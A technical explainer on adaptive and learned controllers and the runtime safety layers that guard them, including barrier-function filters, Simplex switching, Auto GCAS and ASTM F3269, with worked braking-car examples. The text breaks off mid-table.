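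In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström welcomed the challenge but attributed the drift to a lack of persistent excitation. A constant set value provides only enough information to determine one parameter, and the controller was adjusting two. For this plant, every pair of gains with k_r = 0.5 − k_y tracks a constant set value perfectly. Disturbances can therefore push the gains along this line, from about (−0.65, 1.15) towards (−17, 17.5), without any lasting effect on tracking.

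Åström's solution was a set value that varies slowly and strongly enough to determine both gains. Where the designer cannot arrange this, the controller can monitor the excitation and, when there is too little, either add test signals or stop adapting. He summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues agreed that excitation helps but did not think it solved every problem. The set value in their first run provided enough excitation by the usual measure, but at the wrong frequency.

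### Dead zones, leakage and projection

A dead zone stops the updates whenever the error is smaller than a threshold. In the run with a constant disturbance of 3, a threshold of 0.5 would end the drift at k_y = −2.5, which is safe. A threshold of 0.05 would let it continue to −29.5, far beyond the stability limit. The designer therefore has to know roughly how large the disturbances can be.

A dead zone leaves small errors uncorrected, and a small error can hide a large risk. Suppose the braking car is on ice and brakes gently at 1 m/s², and its controller has a dead zone of 0.5 m/s². Learning then stops at λ̂ = 0.75. That estimate implies a stopping distance of 44 m from 20 m/s, but the car needs 133 m.

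Leakage, also called sigma modification, constantly pulls the parameters back towards a default value. With a default of zero, the update law in the drift example becomes

dk_y/dt = −e² − σk_y

For σ = 0.1 the drift again ends at −2.5. But the pull also acts when nothing is wrong, so it can introduce a tracking error. It also erases what the controller has learned. Without new information, a parameter moves halfway back to its default every 7 s. If the car's default is λ̂ = 1, the estimate it learned on ice will return towards 1 while the car cruises towards the next obstacle. A default of 0.2 would be safer but would make the car slow on dry roads. Neural-Fly, the drone controller that learned the effects of wind, also uses leakage, in the term −ρâ.

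Projection keeps the parameters within a fixed range by blocking any update that would take them outside it. Dydek and colleagues' modern controller for the X-15 uses a softer version, in which leakage starts only when the parameters exceed a set size. Within the range, the controller keeps what it has learned.

The range is hard to choose. Limiting k_y to values between −10 and 0 would keep the Rohrs plant stable, but a designer who doesn't know about the lag has no reason to choose −10 as the limit. The range can also exclude the true value. If a fault leaves only a tenth of the braking force and the program restricts λ̂ to values between 0.2 and 1, the program will predict a stopping distance of at most 167 m when the car needs 333 m.

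### The filter in L1 adaptive control

The methods above restrict learning itself. L1 adaptive control, which Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao introduced in the 2000s, instead lets the estimates change very quickly and uses a low-pass filter to remove rapid changes from the resulting command before it reaches the plant. This is meant to combine fast adaptation with guaranteed robustness.

The filter also weakens the correction. Even with perfect estimates, a first-order filter with a cut-off of 5 rad/s leaves 20% of a disturbance at 1 rad/s uncorrected, and it still passes 30% of the adaptive command at 16.1 rad/s, where the Rohrs plant is vulnerable. Lowering the cut-off to 1 rad/s reduces the 30% to 6% but leaves 71% of the 1 rad/s disturbance uncorrected. To choose a good cut-off, the designer needs some idea of the frequency at which the unmodelled dynamics begin.

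The method has been controversial among control theorists. In 2014 Petros Ioannou, Anuradha Annaswamy and other critics argued that very high adaptation gains can cause numerical problems and reduce robustness, and that the filter can worsen performance. Another objection is that the controller may no longer learn anything, because when adaptation is very fast, the estimate mostly reflects the latest gap between prediction and measurement. The controller then acts much like a fixed filter that cancels recent disturbances.

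An adaptive controller that doesn't need to know what form a disturbance takes can have an advantage when the disturbance is unforeseen. In Neural-Fly's wind tunnel tests, for example, the better of L1 adaptive control and a similar method clearly beat the non-adaptive controller without any training on wind.

### A neural network on an F-15

NASA tested a learning network on a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, and in 2006 let it learn during flight. The network responded to differences between the aircraft's motion and a reference model, and did not try to identify their cause. The flight control software imitated two kinds of damage:

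- *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* describes tests with a frozen stabilator, one of the tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. Pilots judged how well the aircraft handled in formation flight.
- *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* covers tests in which the software made the aircraft less stable in pitch, using the small wings near its nose.

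In a follow-on NASA report, Kaneshige and others wrote that the network showed potential to improve performance when the damage made the aircraft less stable, but helped little or not at all when control surfaces failed. The adaptive system was also prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fall out of step and reinforce each other. Adaptation may contribute to this because the pilot has to learn how the aircraft responds while the network keeps changing the response.

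The engineers had limited the network with adjustable learning rates, weight limits, thresholds and a limiter on the signals it could send to the flight controls, according to slides by Bosworth. Weight limits work like projection. These measures restrict how much a network can do, but they don't ensure that its changes suit the pilot.

### Adaptation on a Moon rocket

NASA's Space Launch System has the most cautious of these designs. The rocket's conventional controller computes a command, and the adaptive component only multiplies it by a factor k. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, give a simplified update law:

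(1/c) dk/dt = K_e y_e − K_s y_s − (k − 1)

The first term raises k when the rocket responds more sluggishly than the reference model. The second lowers k when the command contains rapid oscillations, an idea the designers took from the X-15. The last term, leakage, returns k to 1, and the constant c sets how fast k changes. Limits keep k between 0.5 and 2, which correspond to a standard guideline for how far a conventional controller's gain should be able to change before the rocket becomes unstable.

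This controller differs from the MH-96 mainly in that it stays close to a proven design unless something is wrong, whereas the MH-96 raised its gain until oscillation began. Its designers had unforeseen modelling errors in mind. In 1998, for example, the first Delta III rocket was lost after an error in its model led to excessive roll commands, which used up its hydraulic fluid. VanZwieten and colleagues believe a component like theirs might have prevented the loss.

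An F/A-18 fighter flew more than 100 simulated launches in place of the rocket. *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode* describes a test in which the controller had to suppress a vibration of the aircraft's structure. The adaptive component then flew on Artemis I on 16 November 2022 and worked as intended. Because the launch stayed within expectations, it is evidence that adaptation did no harm on a normal flight. The evidence that adaptation can rescue an abnormal flight comes from simulation and the F/A-18.

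### Forgetting in networks that keep learning

Networks that learn during operation face the same problems, but they have many more weights that can drift. As a small example, let the car predict its deceleration as

ŷ = w₁u + w₂u²

Both weights affect the predictions for every command, as in a neural network. Training on a dry road gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which makes all of these predictions correct. For the next week the car only brakes gently, at 1 m/s², while a faulty sensor reads 0.2 m/s² too high. Ordinary gradient updates change each weight in proportion to its effect on the prediction, so the weights settle at w₁ = 1.1 and w₂ = 0.1.

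The prediction for gentle braking now matches the faulty readings exactly, so a monitor that compares the two raises no alarm. But the prediction for an emergency stop has risen from 6 to 10.2 m/s². At that deceleration the car would stop within 20 m, but it actually needs 33 m. The update has overwritten knowledge about emergency stops, which did not occur all week. Machine learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

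A common remedy is replay, which mixes old data into each update. If the updates include earlier emergency stops on a dry road, the weights settle at w₁ = 1.24 and w₂ = −0.04, and the prediction for full braking stays at 6 m/s². However, replay has a similar drawback to leakage, because it keeps the prediction at 6 m/s² even if the car is now on ice, where the correct value is 1.5 m/s².

Old data is useful as long as it still describes the plant, but after an unforeseen change it may not. In 2026, old data helped As and colleagues' policies improve on real robots. But Bartels and colleagues' race car, whose steering changed during the run, did well using data from only the last 13 s of driving.

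Learning can also generate misleading data, because a policy that has become worse still collects the data for the next update. This happened in As and colleagues' robot tests when the critic overrated some actions, and it is a risk whenever Pan and colleagues' drone system retrains its policy during a flight.

Low-rank corrections offer some protection because, if a correction makes the controller worse, a program can restore the old policy exactly by removing it. While the correction is active, however, its low rank does not limit how much it can change the controller's actions.

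Engineers can also test each updated network on stored situations before it takes control. For the car with the faulty sensor, testing the network on a stored emergency stop on a dry road would expose the false prediction of 10.2 m/s². But if the car were on ice, the same test would reject the correct prediction of 1.5 m/s².

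## Enclosing the learned controller in fixed safety rules

Limits on learning make a bad update less likely, but a bad command can still reach the plant. Engineers can therefore put a separate component between the learned controller and the plant to check every command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two basic designs. A safety filter replaces any action that would lead to danger with the nearest safe action. A switching design, called the Simplex architecture, hands the plant to a simpler backup controller and returns control to the learned controller once the danger has passed.

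Both designs ease the verification problem that adaptation creates, because the engineer only has to show that the plant stays safe whatever action the learned controller proposes. That proof covers every value of the adapted parameters, so the engineer doesn't have to repeat it after an update. Hobbs and colleagues add that such a component should increase confidence in a controller but can't substitute for having some confidence in it already.

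### Control barrier functions

A filter needs a measure of how close the plant is to trouble. One such measure is a control barrier function h(x), which is positive inside an invariant set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. Its central condition is

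dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number, the decay rate. The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If the condition always holds, h never drops below h(0)e^(−αt), so a plant that starts inside the invariant set stays there. To qualify as a control barrier function, h must leave the controller a way out: at every state in the set, some action within the actuators' limits has to satisfy the condition.

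At each time step the filter takes the learned controller's proposal u_L and solves

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and the actuator limits.

In most vehicles and robots, dh/dt depends linearly on u, so the problem is a quadratic program, a standard type that a small computer can usually solve many times a second.

For the braking car on a dry road, a suitable function is

h = D − v²/12

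where D is the gap to the obstacle. It equals the gap that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. The gap shrinks at the rate v and the speed falls at the rate u, so

dh/dt = −v + vu/6.

With a decay rate of 1 per second, the condition becomes

u ≥ 6(1 − h/v).

A negative u means acceleration. At 20 m/s, this gives the following limits:

| Gap D | h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
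| 60 m | 26.7 m | Acceleration of up to 2 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | Constant speed or any braking |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | Braking of at least 4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | Full braking only |

If the learned policy commands a constant 20 m/s all the way to the obstacle, the filter changes nothing until the gap is 53.3 m. It then brakes gently, increases the braking to about 5.4 m/s², and lets the car creep the last few centimetres without ever touching the obstacle. If the policy already brakes hard enough, the filter never alters a command.

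The decay rate α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α = 0.2 it would start braking at 133 m, but with α = 5 it would not start until 37.3 m and would then brake abruptly.

The function h must be chosen with care. For the car, the gap D would not work, because its rate of change is −v, which a brake command can't alter at once. The condition would then contain no u, and the filter would have nothing to adjust. High-order barrier functions extend the method to such cases by also taking into account how the rate of change itself changes.

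When a filter has several rules, there may be no action that satisfies all of them. Suppose the car is a bus with standing passengers, and the engineer adds a rule that it must never brake harder than 3 m/s². At 20 m/s and 40 m from the obstacle, the first rule requires braking of at least 4 m/s², so the optimisation has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that detect such conflicts in advance for plants with linear dynamics. For other plants, Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller ready in case the optimisation fails.

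A filter can also keep a plant safe but prevent it from completing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies how filters create unwanted resting points and endless cycles. For example, a learned policy may drive a robot straight towards a goal behind a pillar. The filter removes the forward motion in front of the pillar, and the policy commands no sideways motion, so the robot stops there permanently.

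### Reachability and prediction

The car's h is easy to find because a single formula gives the stopping distance. A walking robot has no such formula, so its engineers have to compute an invariant set numerically.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats the task as a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbance. Let ℓ(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the gap D. The method computes a value V for every state that satisfies

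V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u min_w V(f(x, u, w)) }.

V(x) is the smallest margin the plant will have from x onwards if the controller always chooses the best action and the disturbance always does the most harm. The program starts with V = ℓ on a grid of states and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. In continuous time, the formula becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation.

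The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible invariant set. They are exactly the states from which the controller can keep the plant safe against every disturbance within the assumed bound. This is a hard guarantee, apart from the error of the grid. For the car on a dry road without disturbances, V is exactly D − v²/12, so the barrier function above doesn't exclude any state from which the car can be kept safe.

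The drawback is the size of the grid. With 100 points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 grid points. A drone with six variables would need a trillion, and a full model of a drone has at least twelve. Other methods take less computation, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that for complex plants these methods may find sets far smaller than the largest possible one.

A predictive safety filter plans ahead at each time step instead of relying on a stored map of safe states. It searches for a short plan that keeps the plant in the safe set throughout and ends in a state known to be safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. Among such plans, it picks one whose first action is as close as possible to the learned controller's proposal. The plant carries out only that action, and the filter plans again. If a plan exists now, the rest of it is still available at the next step, so in theory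 the filter never runs out of safe options.

Disturbances can push the plant away from its planned path. Brunke and colleagues describe a common remedy from model predictive control, in which a second controller keeps the true state inside a "tube" around the planned one. The planner stays at least one tube's width away from every constraint. This too gives a hard guarantee, as long as the model and the disturbance bound are right.

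The filter needs computing time during operation and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A car that plans in steps of 0.1 s needs 34 steps to stop from 20 m/s. A filter that could compute only 20 steps, and accepted only plans that end at a standstill, would have to keep the car below 12 m/s.

These methods can also be combined. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) note in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* that filters built on a precomputed invariant set usually act only at its edge, so they intervene abruptly. Their method turns the set into a barrier function by measuring how far the state has moved towards the edge, and a single parameter controls how early the filter acts. A learned approximation makes the filter faster, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version.

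### Handing over to a backup controller

A switching design needs only a yes-or-no decision at each step. In its simplest form, the program predicts the state that the learned controller's action would lead to, and checks whether the backup controller could still recover from there:

u = u_L if f(x, u_L) lies in R, otherwise u = u_B(x)

Here u_B is the backup controller, and R is the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup keeps the plant safe indefinitely. For a car whose backup brakes fully, R is D ≥ v²/12, so at 20 m/s the car needs 33.3 m to stop. It covers 2 m in a tenth of a second at that speed. When it is 35 m from the obstacle, another step at constant speed would leave only 33 m. The backup therefore takes over at 35 m, and the car stops with 1.7 m to spare.

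The recoverable region depends on the backup as much as on the plant. If the backup brakes at only 3 m/s², it has to take over at 67 m. Some plants can't stop, so their backup has to bring them to a different safe state. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling for fixed-wing aircraft and a safe orbit for spacecraft.

Engineers can compute R in advance or simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step. Simulation works better for complicated plants and changing surroundings, since only its settings need updating, but its forecasts are less reliable for longer manoeuvres. Even an unverified program, such as a neural network, can propose the backup manoeuvres, because the monitor accepts a proposal only if the simulated path is safe. If no new proposal passes, the plant completes the last path that did.

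If the backup takes control half a second after the car passes the 33.3 m mark, perhaps because a slow computer delayed the check, the car hits the obstacle at 11 m/s. The engineer therefore has to move the region's boundary farther from the obstacle by the distance the car covers during the longest possible delay.

Switching back too early causes a different problem, called chatter. Suppose the engineer computes the region for brakes of 5 m/s², as a precaution, and the real brakes deliver 6. At 20 m/s, each tenth of a second of full braking then regains 0.4 m of margin, and each tenth without braking uses up 2 m. A switch that returned control at the first opportunity would brake for about half a second, release the brakes for a tenth of a second and brake again. This wears out the brakes and jolts the passengers.

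A latch prevents chatter by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition holds, such as the speed falling below a set value. Some systems return control only after a person has checked and reset them. Other designs blend the two controllers' commands near the boundary, which makes them behave more like a filter.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The longest service record for such a system comes from fighter aircraft, where the unverified controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents pilots from flying an intact aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

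Auto GCAS is a switching design that simulates its backup manoeuvre during flight. It predicts the path of a recovery from the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map. If that path comes too close to the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It hands control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a turn at almost 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the system took over and levelled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

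Before the system entered service in late 2014, the Air Force's research laboratory tested it on 103 flights. These included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave the same numbers as a minimum and announced that Israel's F-16s will also get the system.

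The F-16 count has apparently not changed in years. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) already listed 12 F-16s, along with three F-22s. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin considers only one of them definite. The total is therefore 15 aircraft by the Air Force's count and 13 by Lockheed Martin's. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of these F-16 deaths, which is an estimate rather than an observed rate.

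The system could save pilots only if they accepted it, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system stays passive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a component it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying.

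Researchers ran flight tests in 1995 to find out what counts as interference. Pilots dived towards the ground at different angles and speeds, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and then rated the timing and their own anxiety. Under the limit derived from these ratings, a recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 s before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

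Following the Air Force, the US Navy will begin to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) quotes a budget request in which the Navy said the system could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. The Navy has also tested a similar system for older Hornets. In *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, Briggs (2026) describes how it took control of a low-flying jet seconds before a simulated impact and pulled it up.

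### From human pilots to learned controllers

The record of Auto GCAS applies only partly to learned controllers. Its mathematics is the same whoever or whatever flies the aircraft, but pilots rarely dive at the ground, so the system rarely has to act. A learned controller in an unfamiliar situation might propose dangerous actions every second. The backup would then be in control much of the time, and any flaw in the region or the switch would have many more chances to cause harm.

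In 2022 and 2023, learned controllers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that included mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could disengage the controllers, but DARPA said the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights. This suggests the controllers performed well, but it also means the dogfights did not test the handover to a pilot in an emergency.

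In November 2026 the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced that it had flight-tested its own AI agents aboard a Gripen E (Kolibowski, 2026, *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E*). These agents make tactical decisions, so a check on the control surfaces alone would miss many of their possible mistakes, such as flying a stable aircraft to the wrong place. Hobbs and colleagues describe a nested design for such cases, with a separate monitor and backup for each of the mission plan, the waypoints, the guidance commands and the aircraft's stability.

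A filter can also protect a plant while the controller is still learning, an approach called shielding. The usual alternative is to subtract reward for unsafe actions, but that penalty is hard to weigh against the rest of the reward and doesn't guarantee safety in operation. Researchers have not settled how best to include a filter in training. One difficulty is that a policy trained with a filter may come to depend on it, since the policy isn't penalized for proposing unsafe actions if the filter always corrects them.

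### The ASTM F3269 practice

Certification is one of the main reasons for interest in these designs. Commercial aviation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which means less than one in a billion flight hours. Testing a neural network for a billion flight hours is infeasible, and few networks can be proven to meet the standard.

The standards organisation ASTM International first published practice F3269, another approach for unmanned aircraft, in 2017. It follows the Simplex architecture and allows an aircraft to contain a complex function, such as a learned controller, that developers can't verify to the usual standard. Developers surround this function with a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch, and verify these simpler parts instead. A 2021 revision also allows filters that alter actions without switching fully to a recovery function.

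An aircraft may need several recovery functions, for example to avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Each is simple enough to verify alone, but two hazards can arise at once. One published design handles the most urgent hazard first, as a pilot would, even if avoiding the ground takes the aircraft into a no-fly zone. An integrated system could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both hazards, but Hobbs and colleagues say this makes development much slower and more expensive.

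The monitor and the switch also need to be checked. Because they contain little logic, engineers can often use formal methods, in which a program proves that a design meets its specification in every case. They can verify each part separately by stating what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, then check that the parts' guarantees satisfy one another's assumptions. The proof still depends on assumptions about the physical world, which no program can prove.

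### What the guarantee takes for granted

A guarantee that holds for any learned controller still depends on four things that the engineer fixes in advance:

| Fixed in advance | Braking car | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the plant | Full braking slows the car by 6 m/s² | The aircraft can roll level and pull up as predicted |
| Disturbance bound | No wind and no slope | Margins around the predicted path cover the errors |
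| Sensors | Gap and speed are exact | Position and terrain map are accurate enough |
| List of hazards | A stationary obstacle ahead | The ground |

An engineer can loosen the second assumption at a price. Suppose wind and slopes may change the car's deceleration by up to 1 m/s² either way. The filter must then count on only 5 m/s², so the barrier function becomes h = D − v²/10. With a decay rate of 1 per second, the condition becomes

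u ≥ 6 − 5h/v.

At 20 m/s, the car now has to brake fully at 40 m, where braking at 4 m/s² was enough before. At 60 m, where it could previously accelerate, it has to brake at 1 m/s² or more. In return, the guarantee holds for every combination of wind and slope within the bound, including ones that nobody has recorded. A filter can handle many surprises that its designers never listed, provided their effect on the plant stays within the bound.

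Some disturbances have no convenient bound. For example, engineers often model sensor noise with a normal distribution, which allows arbitrarily large errors with tiny probabilities. Brunke and colleagues describe constraints that must hold only with a chosen probability, which gives a soft guarantee. That probability has to be very high to be useful. At 99.9% per step, with a controller that runs ten times a second, the guarantee permits one violation every 100 seconds on average.

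Sensor errors cause errors in h. A car that travels at 20 m/s but measures 19 m/s overestimates h by more than 3 m. Auto GCAS checks whether its data arrive on time and look reasonable. Without such checks, a failed navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

The list of hazards is the hardest assumption to test, because the proof covers only the hazards on the list. The car's filter accounts only for an obstacle ahead, so it would brake to a stop on a railway crossing, or in front of a lorry following too closely, with every condition in its proof still met.

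Ice violates the first assumption, and researchers have therefore begun to build filters that adapt as well.

### The price of caution

A common objection is that fixed rules make a controller too conservative, because they must hold in the worst case, which seldom occurs. Hobbs and colleagues propose several ways to measure this effect, including how often the safety system intervenes, how much it changes the command, how early it acts and how large a region it leaves to the main controller.

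With a good model, the safety rules can interfere very little with the main controller. In one simulation, a vehicle's main controller accelerates at full power towards a wall. The switching designs and the filters kept the vehicle in nearly the same region, though the filters were slightly more conservative and braked more smoothly. For Auto GCAS, the 1.5 s limit keeps interference below the level pilots notice. These results measure interference, and separate tests would be needed to measure how much performance a learned controller loses behind a filter.

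We can calculate the loss for the braking car by timing its approach, starting at 20 m/s from 167 m away, until it is 1 m from the obstacle. Perfect last-moment braking takes 9.4 s. The filter with a decay rate of 1 per second takes 9.8 s, even if the learned policy never brakes. With a decay rate of 0.2 per second, it takes 25 s. Both filters use the same rule about the obstacle, so the extra 15 s come from a poorly chosen decay rate, not from the guarantee.

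A filter often reduces performance less than other precautions do, because it lets the learned controller act freely when the plant is well within its safety limits. By contrast, a policy without memory that trained on many versions of the plant, like the one on Zhou and colleagues' drone, is cautious all the time.

A filter loses this advantage when its own assumptions have to cover a wide range of conditions. To guarantee a stop on ice, the braking car's backup would have to take over 133 m from the obstacle on every road. On a dry road, the approach would then take 15 s when 10 s would be enough. The objection is right in this case, because most of the lost time comes from what the engineer doesn't know about the plant, and a fixed rule can't adjust during the drive when the road is dry.

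## When the surprise breaks the safety rules' own assumptions

The braking car's safety layer assumes that full braking slows the car at 6 m/s². On ice, full braking slows it at only 1.5 m/s², so the layer's proof no longer applies. Several research groups have therefore built safety layers that change during operation.

### The safety layer on ice

Suppose the learned policy holds 20 m/s and the backup controller takes over at the last moment that the dry-road model allows, 33.3 m from the obstacle. The backup brakes fully, and the car hits the obstacle at

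√(20² − 2 × 1.5 × 33.3) ≈ 17.3 m/s.

The barrier-function filter with a decay rate of 1 per second does slightly better because it starts braking gently at 53.3 m, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 16.5 m/s.

Now let the safety layer adapt, and let it learn the true value λ = 0.25 when the car is 60 m away. On ice the correct barrier function is h = D − v²/3, so h drops at once from 26.7 m to −73.3 m. The layer brakes fully, and the car hits the obstacle at

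√(20² − 2 × 1.5 × 60) ≈ 14.8 m/s.

Learning λ reduced the impact energy by about a quarter compared with the backup that took over at 33.3 m. It could not prevent the crash, because at 20 m/s on ice the car had to start braking 133 m from the obstacle. To stop from 60 m away, the car had to be travelling at 13.4 m/s or less, so the controller would have had to choose that speed earlier.

Adapting a safety rule can therefore prevent a violation only while a safe action remains. If the brakes weaken when the car is 150 m away, it has 16.7 m, or 0.8 s, to detect the change and brake fully. The evidence may also arrive too late. Ice shows only once the car brakes, and the dry-road filter does not brake until the car is 53.3 m away, which is 80 m too late. An adaptive safety layer needs either an early source of information, such as a road thermometer or a brake test, or enough margin to stay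 safe while it learns.

### A teacher that corrects the learner

*Runtime Learning Machine* (2025) describes a switching design in which the backup controller also trains the learned one. The learned controller (the "student") is a reinforcement learning agent that keeps learning on the real plant, while the backup (the "teacher") is a simpler controller based on physics. A coordinator switches control between them.

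The state s measures the plant's deviation from its goal. Engineers choose a matrix P in advance, which defines an ellipsoid inside the safe set called the safety envelope:

sᵀPs ≤ 1

The coordinator triggers the teacher at step k if the state has just left the envelope:

s(k−1)ᵀPs(k−1) ≤ 1 and s(k)ᵀPs(k) > 1

The teacher then keeps control for a fixed number of steps τ:

a(t) = a_teacher(t) for t = k, …, k + τ, otherwise a(t) = a_student(t).

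A Simplex design with a latch would work in much the same way. The new part is what the teacher does after it takes over:

1. It inserts the measured state ŝ into the plant's equations of motion, which gives a linear model for that state.
2. It sets a target χŝ, where χ is a number between 0 and 1 that is small enough to put the target inside the envelope.
3. It solves a set of matrix inequalities for a feedback gain and for a "patch", an ellipsoid around the target in which that gain keeps the plant safe. This takes 0.01 to 0.04 s.
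4. It applies the gain and corrects the student's training data. The stored experience contains the teacher's action instead of the student's, with the reward recalculated to match.

A theorem states that the patch lies inside the safe set, that the plant moves closer to the target at every step, and that the commands stay within the actuators' limits. It assumes that the sensors, computers and mechanical parts work correctly. It also assumes a limit on how much the mismatch between model and plant can change as the state changes. In one experiment, this limit was a tenth of the change in the state. The proof also treats the mismatch as zero at the target, which the stated assumption does not ensure. A steady force that the model leaves out, such as the weight of a payload, would produce a mismatch there.

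The teacher updates the state in its equations but not the parameters. For the braking car, it would use the current speed but keep λ at 1. The ice would count as mismatch, and the theorem would cover it only if the mismatch stayed within the bound.

The first experiment simulated a cart that balances a pole. The friction was outside the range the student had trained on, and random disturbances altered the student's commands. In the plotted runs, the cart stayed in its safe set at every stage of learning. Two other reinforcement learning agents left the safe set, with or without a fixed backup. After about 15 episodes, the teacher rarely had to intervene. After 20, the student was started from ten random points without the teacher and stayed inside the envelope, so it had apparently learned from the corrections.

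The researchers then tested a real four-legged robot, which had to keep its speed within 0.3 m/s and its height within 15 cm of the commanded values. They disturbed it in five ways that the student had never encountered:

- random changes to its commands
- a payload of about 1.8 kg dropped on its back
- a kick
- a push from the side
- a "denial-of-service" fault, which can come from delayed or blocked communication.

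The robot stayed within its limits under three combinations of these faults. The results are a video and recorded trajectories, without success rates, so they show that the design can cope with such faults but not how reliably. The denial-of-service fault also violates the theorem's assumption of working hardware, so the theorem doesn't cover that case and the test is the only evidence for it.

*Runtime Learning Machine* presents all this as tolerance of unknown unknowns, which its appendix models as disturbances with an unpredictable distribution but fixed bounds. But a disturbance with a known bound is a known unknown, even if its distribution is unpredictable. The appendix excludes unbounded events such as earthquakes, on the grounds that there is no probabilistic way to handle them.

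Two related designs keep the teacher-student division. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) applies it to a robot that follows waypoints to a destination. Mao and colleagues also aim to tolerate unknown unknowns, such as unpredictable weather and wild terrain, and again prove safety within a patch that the teacher computes during operation.

### Moving the switching threshold

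The physics-based teacher needs equations of motion, which are hard to obtain for a plant that steers by camera images. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) start from a safety filter that is itself a neural network. Its output Q(y, u) approximates a reachability value, the smallest safety margin the plant will have if it takes action u in situation y and then acts as safely as possible. The backup policy picks the action with the highest Q. An ordinary filter of this kind switches to the backup policy when Q for the main policy's action falls below a fixed threshold.

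Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai's method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering, raises the threshold when recent predictions have been too optimistic. After each step it does the following:

1. It uses the new observation to calculate R, the value that Q should have had: R = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ min{ℓ, V}. Here ℓ is the safety margin before the step, V is the highest Q available after it, and γ is a discount factor of 0.98.
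2. It records how far the prediction was too high, S = max{Q − R, 0}. If S exceeds the current allowance q, the step counts as an error (err = 1), and otherwise err = 0.
3. It adjusts a working error rate: α_t ← α_t + η(α − err), where α is the target rate and η sets the speed of adjustment.
4. It sets q so that a share 1 − α_t of the recorded values of S lies at or below it.
5. It lets the main policy act only if Q ≥ q + γε + (1 − γ)ℓ, where ε is a small extra margin. Otherwise the backup acts.

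The experiments used α = 0.2 and η = 0.05 for the first task, so each error lowers α_t by 0.04 and each step without one raises it by 0.01. If α_t starts at 0.2, five errors in a row bring it to zero. The allowance q then becomes infinite, and the backup takes over. After a long period without errors, α_t is higher, so the filter takes longer to react.

If α_t starts at 0.2, the theorem guarantees that the average error rate over T steps exceeds 0.2 by at most 17/T, which is 0.017 after 1,000 steps. Unlike basic conformal prediction, the theorem does not require exchangeable data, so it applies to successive readings from one drive.

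Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It allows the filter's uncertainty estimate to be wrong in one step out of five on average, so 800 error-free steps followed by 200 errors in a row would still satisfy it. The guarantee also applies to the network's safety values rather than to actual collisions. R comes partly from the same network as Q, so if both are wrong in the same way, the method records no error.

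The tests were simulations. In the first task, a car steered around two obstacles, and its speed and steering could vary randomly in ways not seen in training. The second driving task was harder and had movable obstacles. The table gives the average number of steps per run that the network itself rated as unsafe, with α = 0.2. Runs lasted about 600 steps in the first task and 1,000 in the second.

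| Test | Main policy alone | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
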